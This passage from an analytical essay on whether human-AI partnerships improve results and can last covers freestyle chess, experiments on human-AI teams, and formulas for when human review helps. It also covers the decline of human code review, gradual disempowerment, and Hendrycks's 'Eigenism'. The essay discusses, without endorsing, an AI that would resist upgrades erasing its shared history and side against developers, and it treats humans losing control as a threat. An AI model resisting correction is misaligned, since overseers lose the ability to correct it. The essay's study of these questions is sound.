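The advantage of adding a person to a chess engine did not last indefinitely. A team using Hydra's hardware won the second freestyle tournament, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. The sixth, in June 2007, had 112 entrants from 30 countries. A 32-processor machine playing on its own finished first in the qualifying stage, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). By 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see much advantage in adding a person.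 At the Ultimate Challenge, a 2017 freestyle event, an engine came first and the best human-computer team came third. Kasparov said that year that a team with the right operator could still beat the best machines.

A handful of tournaments is not enough to date the change exactly. But a machine could take over the amateurs' method, because programmers can write software that compares several engines' evaluations and spends more time on the lines where they differ.

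### Correspondence chess today

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move, and the international federation lets them use engines. If people could still improve on a modern engine's play, it would probably show here, since they have time to study the engine's moves and look for better ones. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98 per cent of games in many correspondence tournaments now end in draws. Because the usual tiebreaks can no longer separate the players, Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, organised a tournament of 13 strong players, which began in November 2025, to test a scoring system that distinguishes between kinds of draw.

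The world championship looks much the same. According to a forum thread, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio*, nobody in the 32nd final won or lost more than two games except the player who finished last. One contributor checked a couple of that player's losses with an engine and found the final positions even, so he had probably stopped playing for some other reason.

So many games are drawn that even the best players can hardly ever use their own judgement to beat an opponent who also has an engine. This doesn't prove that human judgement is worthless. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and if engines are close to perfect, there is almost nothing left for anyone to add. Scientific research has no such ceiling in sight, so a human contribution might last longer there than it did in chess, although a machine could also go on finding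 improvements after people no longer could.

### What the experiments found

Experiments on human-AI teams cover many more kinds of work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. Many had several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons.

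On average, the teams did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The difference was −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which is usually considered small. It is measured in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The teams did much better than people alone, by 0.64, so many of the experiments would have looked like successes to someone who never tested the AI by itself.

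| Comparison with the better partner alone | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All tasks | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 |
| Human better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the human | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks was not statistically significant, because only 34 of the comparisons involved them, but the difference between creative and decision tasks was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing a report or making a picture involves both inspiration and routine work, so each partner can do a different part. In most of the decision tasks, the AI and the human each made the whole decision, and the human then chose between the two decisions. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to each partner in advance. Their average result was also positive but not statistically significant.

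The result depended most on whether people or the AI did better alone. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same design and an equally accurate AI system for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When the task was to identify birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the difference to people who are good at a task also knowing when to trust themselves. People who could barely spot a fake review also could not tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

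Chess partly contradicts this pattern. Cramton and Stephen were far weaker players than their programs, yet their team beat machines. They contributed by deciding what the computers should examine, not by preferring their own moves to the computers', so the arrangement was closer to a division of labour than to a second opinion.

On average, it made no significant difference whether the AI explained its answer or stated how confident it was. This is a problem for Tong's account, in which explanation comes first and leads to mutual adaptation, then to a shared understanding of the task. A defender of the account could reply that adaptation takes months and most experiments last about an hour.

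Results differed greatly between experiments, which the averages do not show, and researchers chose tasks that were convenient to study. Vaccaro and colleagues also excluded any task that a human or an AI could not do alone, which rules out some of the partnerships Licklider most wanted. Their collection ends in mid-2023, so it includes hardly any work with the language models people now use.

Later results with language models are mixed. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong. The language models identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when given the descriptions directly. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 35 per cent of cases, no better than a group without the models.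 Many left out symptoms when describing the case or did not adopt a correct suggestion. Developers have since replaced those models, but better models still can't use symptoms that people leave out.

Anthropic's comparison of its models' proposals with researchers' own next steps leaves more room for a human contribution, provided someone can tell when to overrule the model.

### When a correction helps

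How well a person has to tell right answers from wrong ones can be worked out exactly. Suppose an AI system answers correctly with probability *a*. A person reviews each answer and can change it. She spoils a fraction *f* of the right answers and repairs a fraction *r* of the wrong ones. The team's accuracy is then

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

The first term counts the right answers that she leaves alone, and the second counts the wrong ones that she repairs. The team beats the AI if this sum is greater than *a*, which means that her repairs must outnumber the answers she spoils: (1 − *a*)*r* > *af*. Dividing both sides by *ar* gives the override condition:

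*f*/*r* < (1 − *a*)/*a*.

A reviewer improves on an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time only if the share of right answers she spoils (*f*) is less than 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, times the share of wrong answers she repairs (*r*). Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are right and 200 wrong. If she repairs half of the wrong ones, she gains 100 right answers, so she helps only if she spoils fewer than 100 of the 800 that were already right, or one in eight. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the limit falls to 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01. Repairing half of the ten wrong answers gains five, so she helps only if she spoils fewer than five of the other 990. On yes-or-no questions, a reviewer who overrides answers at random has *f* equal to *r*, so she worsens the results of any system that is right more than half the time.

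For the system that scored 73 per cent on both birds and hotel reviews, the limit is about 0.37. On birds, the people repaired 17 more answers in every 100 than they spoiled. The system got 27 in every 100 wrong, so the people must have repaired at least 63 per cent of its errors. On hotel reviews, they spoiled four more answers in every 100 than they repaired.

Better AI makes the condition harder to meet because it lowers the limit and probably lowers *r* too, since the remaining mistakes are likely to be the ones people find hardest to see. A reviewer who has just read several hundred correct answers may also stop looking closely. If a second AI system can check the first one's answers, the fair comparison is between the reviewer and both systems together.

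The condition is less severe if mistakes differ in cost. Suppose an undetected error costs *L* and each right answer she spoils costs *c*. She then does more good than harm if

*f*/*r* < [(1 − *a*)/*a*] × (*L*/*c*).

An engineer may be able to stop a machine's plan but not replace it. Stopping a good plan delays the project by a day, while letting a bad one through may cause a bridge to collapse. If the second outcome is 1,000 times as bad as the first and the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, her review does more good than harm as long as *f*, the share of good plans she stops, is less than about ten times *r*, the share of bad plans she stops. If the two outcomes were equally bad, *f* would have to be less than about 0.01 times *r*. Human review can therefore be worth keeping for rare and dangerous decisions long after it has stopped being worthwhile for ordinary ones. Even then,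 she has to catch some of the bad plans, and a second machine might catch more of them with fewer false alarms.

The override condition also does not apply when there is no finished answer to override, as when a novelist develops a plot with an AI system rather than judging whether its answers are right. This may be one reason the experiments found better results for creation tasks than for decision tasks.

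### The speed limit

A partnership can pass the test of accuracy and still be much slower than a machine working by itself. By Amdahl's law, if people keep a share *h* of a project's work at their usual speed and machines do the rest *k* times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

If a project used to take 100 days and people still do ten days of the work, machines that are 100 times faster finish the other 90 days' work in 0.9 days. The project then takes 10.9 days, which is about nine times faster. Infinitely fast machines would reduce it to ten days, so a human share of 10% limits the speedup to ten times.

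| Human share (*h*) | Machines 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

As the machines get faster, the human share, *h*, increasingly limits the overall speedup. With *h* at 0.1, going from machines that are 100 times faster to infinitely fast ones adds less than 1× to the overall speedup, while cutting *h* to 0.01 raises the cap tenfold. An organisation in a hurry will therefore look for human steps to remove.

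Code review shows how this happens. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that colleagues normally review before the company adopts it. By April 2026 the average developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the order, and the company marked about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI.

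The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that at least one other person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. Judging by their comments, people also read less carefully. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent, and many reviewers approved more changes without comment.

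These figures give an estimate of how much careful human review grew. If the number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1 while the share receiving a written comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent, the number with a comment rose by a factor of 3.1 × 0.21/0.39, or about 1.7. That is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. If the company had kept the old share of commented reviews, with the same people commenting at the same rate, its output could have grown only by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 3.1. He and colleagues did not measure *h*, but the company clearly got past the limit on human reading by having people read a smaller share of the work.

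The company's code does not seem to have become worse after it dropped much of its human review, at least at first. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes than before, and bug fixes did not become noticeably more common after AI-written changes. One explanation is that the dropped review had never prevented many errors. Another is that the damage takes longer to appear, for instance as code that nobody at the company understands well enough to change. The results rule out a sudden drop in quality but not a slow one. The company also had an unusually generous budget for AI tools, so other firms may change more slowly.

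Public code shows a similar but less uniform trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for it. For a group labelled "fleet operators", the rate of human review fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

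When people do review AI-written code, it may take them longer. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to adoption, though they needed no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. It also cites research showing that people reviewing AI-written code often steer the AI agent instead of checking its work independently. That may be a better use of their time, as it was for the chess amateurs, but it leaves the code without an independent reviewer.

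### Goals, legitimacy and local knowledge

Many defenders of partnership would accept these calculations but reply that people are there to supply goals, make decisions legitimate, and contribute knowledge of their own circumstances that no machine has recorded, rather than to make the machine more accurate. In 1960, Licklider gave people the job of setting goals and criteria. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise say that comparing a human-AI team with a human alone makes sense where law, ethics or safety forbids full automation, or where the AI does not share people's values.

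The point about goals is sound. If the residents of a town would rather have a swimming pool than a library, an AI system's superior knowledge of architecture does not make them wrong. It might predict their vote very accurately, but that would not give it the authority to decide for them. People also can't always state their goals once and leave, because they often find out what they want by seeing what is possible and what they would have to give up. They may need to come back to the question many times.

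But this reply gives up the claim that people make the partnership more intelligent. A child who asks her mother, a mathematician, to solve a puzzle sets the goal and may get exactly the answer she wanted, but she doesn't become a better mathematician. Similarly, people who choose goals for a superintelligence could have an enormous influence on what happens without thinking any better than they do now. The ambitious form of co-superintelligence requires them to think better.

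Local knowledge, by contrast, does improve performance. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, and that no central planner can collect it all. A nurse may know that a patient has stopped taking his tablets when the hospital's AI system has no record of it. She can then correct the system's advice with very little risk of replacing a right answer with a wrong one, so she meets the override condition even if the system is nearly always right. But she could instead tell the system about the tablets and let it revise its advice. Her contribution would then be information rather than judgement, and she would be needed only while the system had no other way to get that information.

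Legitimacy does not depend on accuracy in this way. People may reasonably insist that only a body they elected can raise their taxes, even if a machine would set better ones. This can justify a permanent human role, but that role has drawbacks, which the same formulas describe. Suppose an AI system is right 99 per cent of the time, and the people with authority over it reject 5 per cent of its right answers and repair half of its wrong ones. Overall accuracy then falls to 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 94.6 per cent. The time they spend deliberating also becomes part of *h*. A society might gladly accept the lower accuracy and the added time for the right to make its own decisions, but it could not then defend the arrangement as a way to get better answers.

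A human-AI partnership would also have to ensure that the human actually makes decisions. An official who approves everything without reading it barely reduces accuracy or speed, because she decides almost nothing. The people affected could fairly question whether her approval means anything.

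## Whether the partnership can last

A human role that improves results today may still disappear as machines become more capable. A lasting partnership needs a stable coupling, in which neither partner pushes out, absorbs or disables the other as their abilities change. On the human side, people can be removed, become dependent or be absorbed. A hospital removes its radiologists if it dismisses them because an AI system reads scans better. The radiologists become dependent if they keep their jobs but can no longer read a scan when the system is down. They would be absorbed if they became parts of a larger whole that they couldn't live outside and that arranged their lives for its own benefit. These failures need different remedies. For example, a law that guarantees the radiologists' jobs prevents their removal but doesn't preserve their ability to read scans.

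### Why competitors might drop people

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined people who have copied their minds into computers and can rent mental abilities from specialists. They would have little reason to learn arithmetic, to put their own thoughts into words, or eventually to manage their own lives if suppliers did these things better and more cheaply. Keeping these abilities would be a hobby, like growing vegetables, and harmless for anyone who could afford it. Under harsh competition, however, those who outsourced everything would multiply faster, and conscious, human-like minds might die out even though nobody wanted that.

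The same reasoning threatens a partnership between a person and a much more capable machine. It needs four premises:

1. Once machines are good enough, the human partner costs more than she adds.
2. An organisation can drop her without losing anything else it needs.
3. Competition is strong enough for organisations that drop people to displace those that keep them.
4. Nobody can bind all the competitors to keep people.

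The first premise is plausible for most ordinary work, given the override condition and the speed limit. The second fails wherever the law requires a person or customers want one. For example, spectators still follow the human world chess championship, although engines have outplayed people for two decades. These exceptions protect particular jobs, but they don't obviously cover scientific research, where customers mostly want the result.

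The third premise is a matter of degree. Suppose two economies start out equal. One keeps people in every important decision and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other removes them and grows by 5 per cent. After a century, the first economy produces only 13 per cent of their joint output, but its own output has grown 19-fold, so its people may live very well. If the second economy grew by 50 per cent a year instead, the first would fall below a tenth of 1 per cent of the total within 20 years. Even then, a shrinking share doesn't by itself hurt anyone, but it becomes dangerous when the richer economy can outbid the other for land and energy that both need, or can take them.

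Bostrom's answer to the fourth premise was a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the highest level, such as a world government. It could tax or forbid the ways of life that would otherwise win. This would end the competition, but people would have nowhere else to go if the singleton stopped serving them.

### Institutions that stop needing people

A loss of economic share is worse if institutions treat people well mainly because they need them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this is the case. They think that being needed may give people more influence over economies and states than voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Wages make up about 60 per cent of US national income and consumer spending about 70 per cent of demand, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for one another. States need people to pay taxes, staff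 offices and fight, and any of those people can refuse. If machines do this work instead, people lose that leverage even if no law changes.

Institutions can drift away from what people want even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asks. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution would correct another's drift. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence regulation. If the state instead taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens rely on it for their living, but it no longer needs their taxes. In the mildest outcome, relative disempowerment, people are richer than today but decide less and less. In the worst, they can't afford food or energy even though the economy is booming by the usual measures.

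The evidence for the political step comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can ignore taxpayers. That evidence is mixed. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found that reliance on natural resources did not promote dictatorship. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil. Pensioners are another counterexample, since rich democracies support millions of people whose labour they no longer need. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners have working children, and that even an oil state needs human soldiers. No state has yet been able to do without people, so history can't show how such a state would behave.

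Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* counts only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that it depicts a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people usually organise against changes that threaten them. He expects fear of very advanced AI to cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. Different countries might also take different paths, or reverse course.

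The possibility that people would resist is a fair criticism of any claim that disempowerment will proceed smoothly. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that pressure in one institution spreads to the others, but this doesn't show that resistance must fail. However, resistance is most likely to succeed early, while workers can still strike and officials can still refuse orders. It could also be weakened if only some countries restrained AI, because they would face rivals that had not.

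Expecting disempowerment may also bring it about. Jedlička cites the case of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process in professional training. If firms and students expect machines to take over a profession, they stop investing in the skills it needs, and the profession then has to rely on machines sooner. To give warning while people still have the power to act, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, along with the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

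### How separate partners become one organism

Absorption has happened several times in the history of life. In a major evolutionary transition in individuality, units that used to reproduce separately become parts of a new individual that reproduces as a whole. Genes joined to form chromosomes, and single cells formed animals and plants. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) distinguishes two main kinds. In a fraternal transition, the partners are relatives, like the cells of one body. In an egalitarian transition, they are unrelated, like the two microbes that gave rise to the complex cell from which all animals, plants and fungi descend.

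A partnership called "egalitarian" can still be unequal. One of those two microbes was a bacterium, and its descendants are the mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's usable energy. Related free-living bacteria typically have thousands of genes, but a human mitochondrion has 37, and only 13 of them code for proteins. It needs more than 1,000 different proteins to work, and the cell's nucleus holds the genes for nearly all of them. A mitochondrion can't live outside the cell, and the cell breaks down mitochondria that malfunction. Yet the bacterium was extraordinarily successful in evolutionary terms, because it left so many descendants.

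Partners in such a union stop competing mainly because they have to reproduce together. A mitochondrion that damages its cell usually destroys its own chance of being passed on. Most animals also inherit mitochondria only from their mother, which limits competition between two parental lines inside one cell. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) lists cooperation, division of labour, and the suppression or channelling of conflict as trends that reinforce one another in a major transition.

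The conflict has not entirely disappeared, even after more than a billion years. Most flowering plants pass on mitochondria through their seeds, not their pollen. A mitochondrial gene can therefore spread by stopping the plant from making pollen, which leaves more resources for seeds, and some plants carry such genes. Many of these species have evolved genes in the nucleus that restore pollen production.

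### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

In a 2025 opinion piece in the journal PNAS, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued that humans and AI could go through a transition of this kind (Santa Fe Institute, *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, 2025). According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they see early signs in AI's influence on whom people meet and which jobs they get, and in people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. In one possible future, humans would provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the "informational hub".

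In that division of labour, humans would be like the mitochondria, supplying the energy, and the AI would be like the nucleus, holding most of the information. Hochberg finds the prospect "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many of the major transitions in evolution reduced the autonomy of the parts but produced more complex and stable organisation. But that stability is a property of the whole, and natural selection would favour a human-AI composite that left more successors, whether or not the people in it were free or happy.

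The proposal sets definite conditions, so it can be tested. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, requires that children inherit the interactions with AI that affect how well they survive and reproduce. He suggests this could be done by copying algorithms from the parents' devices to devices assigned to their children. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* then describes three routes. In the first, AI systems might persist without reproducing and change which human traits succeed. In the second, they might form evolving lineages of their own and pair up with humans. In the third, parents might pass AI on to their children as part of their development. Only the second and third routes could produce a new individual, and Rainey places today's language models on the first.

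Under present commercial practice, natural selection is unlikely to make a human-AI partnership last. A child doesn't inherit her mother's chatbot. She can subscribe to whatever model is popular when she is old enough, so the supplier's success depends on winning subscribers and hardly at all on whether any particular family has descendants. Biologists would call this horizontal transmission, and it selects much less strongly than inheritance for partners that keep their hosts healthy. AI would also change beyond recognition before natural selection could do much to the pair, since ten human generations take about 250 years and developers replace their models every few months.

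Other researchers have mostly questioned what the proposal would show, and few have tried to refute it. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, says he is supplementing the framework rather than criticising it, but he asks what further organisation would make the composite a *cognitive* individual. A couple and their AI systems could, like a cell, reproduce as a unit without thinking as one. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue that contained Rainey's earlier paper, calls this line of enquiry more speculative than the others in the issue and asks how anyone could assess guesses about a higher-level organism that may not exist yet.

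Rainey sets out conditions under which a transition could happen, without predicting that it will. He also describes a hostile alternative, in which something that arises within a lineage can end up living at its expense. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, for example, certain cancers have gained the ability to spread from one animal to another and now evolve as parasites in their own right. He warns that people may be slow to recognise a transition involving AI, because AI first appears as an ordinary tool.

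Absorption in the strict biological sense is therefore a remote prospect. A looser kind could come much sooner through competition between companies or countries, which can copy a successful way of organising people within years. People in such an organisation might become unable to leave it. If mitochondria are a guide, being unable to leave would make the arrangement more durable and the people weaker.

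### Losing skills and gaining them

Dependence is the only one of the three failures that researchers can already measure. Gutoreva and colleagues argue that the danger is "unstructured delegation", in which people hand over tasks without deciding which abilities they need to keep. They don't consider losing a skill dangerous in itself, since writing and calculators also changed what people needed to do in their heads. For a partnership, the most important abilities are those a person needs to judge the machine.

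The best-known medical evidence comes from Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

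The likely explanation is that doctors who are used to a highlighted screen search less carefully without one. But the study did not assign patients at random, and the doctors' total workload, counting examinations with AI, nearly doubled. Even with the AI switched on, they found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided a few months earlier. Something other than lost skill, such as haste or a healthier group of patients, may therefore explain part of the drop.

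Randomised trials have tested learning more directly. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, without AI, that half scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The assistant did not make them significantly faster either. Those who left the coding to the AI did worst, while those who asked it to explain concepts did about as well as people without it. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones may have learned more however they used it.

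A larger experiment by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), randomised this choice. Nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutor version that gave hints designed by teachers, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutor raised them by 127 per cent. In an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the tutor scored about the same. The tutor's design therefore prevented the harm but produced no lasting gain.

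Professional Go players seem to have gained from AI. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues used a strong Go program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves hardly changed for decades, then rose after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these moves got better over time. Some of the improvement may come from memorised openings, but it lasted for years and extended across the profession.

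The most important difference may be that tournament rules forbid Go professionals from using AI during a game, so they study with it to improve their own play. A doctor who always has AI available doesn't have that reason to improve. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because continuous use of autopilots could weaken their skills. Similar practice in medicine would harm patients if doctors were less likely to find growths without AI. Hospitals could avoid that by testing doctors on recorded examinations, some with the AI's highlighting removed and some with it in the wrong place.

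Practice would maintain people's ability to judge machines roughly like today's. It would help much less with a system whose reasoning no human had ever been able to follow, because people would have no earlier skill to preserve.

### Laws that require a human decision

The simplest way to keep humans from being removed from decisions is to require their involvement by law. Since 2025, California has required that a licensed health professional, not an algorithm alone, decide whether a health insurer can refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. The European Union's AI Act will go further for some uses of biometric identification by requiring two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

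Such a law needs a legislature to pass it, a regulator to inspect firms, and courts to punish those that ignore it. If one insurer cheats, the others can report it, and a fine can take away what it saved. It is harder to respond when another jurisdiction has no such law. An insurer can't move Californian patients to another state to avoid the rule, but a company can move its software research almost anywhere. These laws therefore work best for decisions tied to a place, such as medical care, trials and land use, and worst for AI research, where removing humans would matter most to the idea of co-superintelligence.

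A company can also obey the letter of the law by hiring people to approve whatever the machine proposes. Rules against this would make keeping people more expensive, which would make companies more tempted to move elsewhere.

### Pacing AI development

Laws, training and research on comprehension take years, so some people want to slow AI development to a speed that institutions can match. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) called for deliberate pacing of automated AI development. Such pacing would need the cooperation of every developer close to the frontier, and of the governments that could enforce an agreement or help their own companies evade it.

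How much one developer gains by defecting depends on how strict the agreement is and how long the others take to notice. If developers agree to advance at a fraction *p* of full speed, and a defector runs at full speed for *d* months before the others find out, its lead is

*d*(1 − *p*) months of full-speed progress.

If AI developers agree to work at half speed, one that secretly works at full speed for six months gains a three-month lead, compared with six months under a complete pause. The lead could be larger if better AI systems speed up later research. A moderate slowdown is therefore easier to sustain than a full stop, and quick detection matters as much as a strict limit. Inspectors could count chips and measure the electricity used by data centres, but they would find it much harder to detect an improved algorithm running on the same chips.

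Governments have taken steps towards talks on AI risk but have not agreed on a common pace of development. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. On the same day, he and leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would police themselves. Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. The dialogue could lead to inspections, but until then each side has to guess whether the other is restraining its AI development.

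Pacing also leaves the competition argument intact, so the delay is valuable only if people use it to put something more lasting in place.

### AI systems bound to particular people

Laws and pacing both restrain AI from outside. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks wants to give AI systems a reason of their own to keep people, beyond any values they might help to design. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, starts from the fact that an AI system can be copied, paused or merged, so it is unclear what counts as its survival. He proposes that identity is a pattern of information that several carriers can hold to different degrees. An AI with this view of itself would try to maximise

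*S* = Σ *c*(*i*) × *w*(*i*),

where *w*(*i*) is how well some person or machine *i* is doing and *c*(*i*) is how much of the AI's own pattern *i* carries. If a system shares years of private conversation and joint projects with someone, part of its pattern lives in her, and her wellbeing becomes part of its self-interest. Hendrycks therefore regards personalisation and privacy as safety measures. A single model that treats hundreds of millions of users alike has no strong tie to any of them.

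To calculate *c*, he treats the pattern as separate pieces of information and divides the credit for each piece equally among everyone who carries it. Suppose half of an AI's pattern is history it shares with one woman, and it alone carries the other half. The AI's own *c* is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and hers is 0.25, so it gives her wellbeing a third of the weight it gives its own. If the AI makes nine identical copies of itself, the shared history has eleven carriers, and her *c* falls to 0.5/11, or about 0.05. Because an AI can copy itself easily, the bond is easy to weaken.

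A worse problem is that the formula can make the AI better off when the woman dies, although the theory is supposed to make her death a loss to the AI. If the AI keeps its records after she dies, she no longer shares the credit, and the AI's own *c* rises from 0.75 to 1. If its wellbeing stays at 10 and hers was 6, *S* rises from 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9 to 10. Hendrycks could answer that some of the pattern exists only in her memory, or that the AI would miss her and its wellbeing would fall. He also offers the formula as a starting point. But a capable AI could record more and more of what she remembers, so a stable bond would need a measure that values her continued life as well as the information she carries.

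Hendrycks gives other reasons why the arrangement might hold once AI systems are the stronger partners. An attack on people would harm the many AI systems bonded to them, and those systems would defend their human companions. An AI that abandoned a weaker partner would also look unreliable to other AI systems. And because every AI will one day be obsolete, it has an interest in a custom of caring for predecessors. These incentives depend on how many AI systems are bonded to people, since a defector faces a strong alliance only if most of them are. If most are instead cheap generic systems, a reputation for loyalty to humans may count for little, and people without a bonded AI have no defender of their own.

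Developers would have to cooperate from the beginning, by giving up the convenience of offering everyone the same model and by leaving private memories alone. One company could defect by selling a cheaper generic system, and competition would favour it. Hendrycks compares the relationship he wants to the one between coral and the algae living inside it. The coral shelters the algae, and the algae supply it with energy. That partnership is very old, but when the sea becomes too warm, the coral expels its algae, turns white, and often starves.

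The bond also conflicts with human control. Hendrycks expects an AI that values its shared history to accept upgrades that preserve that history and resist those that erase it. A developer who discovered that such an AI had become dangerous might need to erase that history, and the person closest to the AI might take its side.

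## Who survives a merger, and whose values govern it

A bond like the one Hendrycks proposes leaves two parties who can quarrel or separate, whereas a merger would leave only one. A merger would protect the human partner only if she survives it and the merged being acts on her values. Both conditions would be in doubt even if engineers solved every problem of surgery and bandwidth.

### Replacing a brain bit by bit

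*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014), an excerpt from a 2010 paper, gives the best-known argument that a person could survive having their brain replaced with silicon. In its example, doctors replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that responds to signals exactly as the old tissue did. After 100 months he has no biological brain left.

Chalmers argues first that Dave would still be conscious. The circuits do what the tissue did, so Dave behaves as before and still says he is conscious. If his consciousness vanished at one step, we could divide that step into smaller ones until the loss of a single neuron ended it, which is hard to believe. If it faded gradually, he might spend a month seeing only black and white while sincerely reporting colours. Chalmers finds that implausible too, because Dave would be badly wrong about his own experience even though his thinking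 worked perfectly. He concludes that Dave would probably stay conscious throughout. Philosophers who think that only living tissue can be conscious reject this, and Chalmers grants that nobody knows why even brains are conscious.

The argument about identity is shorter:

1. Each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's.
2. If so, the Dave of month 100 is the Dave who started.
3. The wholly artificial Dave is therefore Dave.

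Anyone who denies the first premise has to say that replacing 1 per cent of a brain can end a person. If the steps are smaller, they have to say that replacing a single neuron can, even though people lose neurons all the time. Chalmers is reasonably confident that Dave survives gradual replacement. He is much less sure that Dave would survive a scan that copies the whole brain at once and destroys it. If the scan left the brain intact, most people would say that the copy was somebody else, and it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn the copy into Dave.

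Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, replies that he could probably survive having a Lego brick in place of 1 per cent of his brain but not 90 per cent, so surviving the first step does not guarantee surviving the last. Unlike a brick, Chalmers's circuits perform the functions of neurons, but Weir answers that this matters only if preserving the brain's functions preserves the person, which is what Chalmers set out to prove. Weir also takes up an objection by the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider that consciousness might continue throughout the process without belonging to the same person, since a new mind could take over halfway without a gap.

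### Schneider's warning

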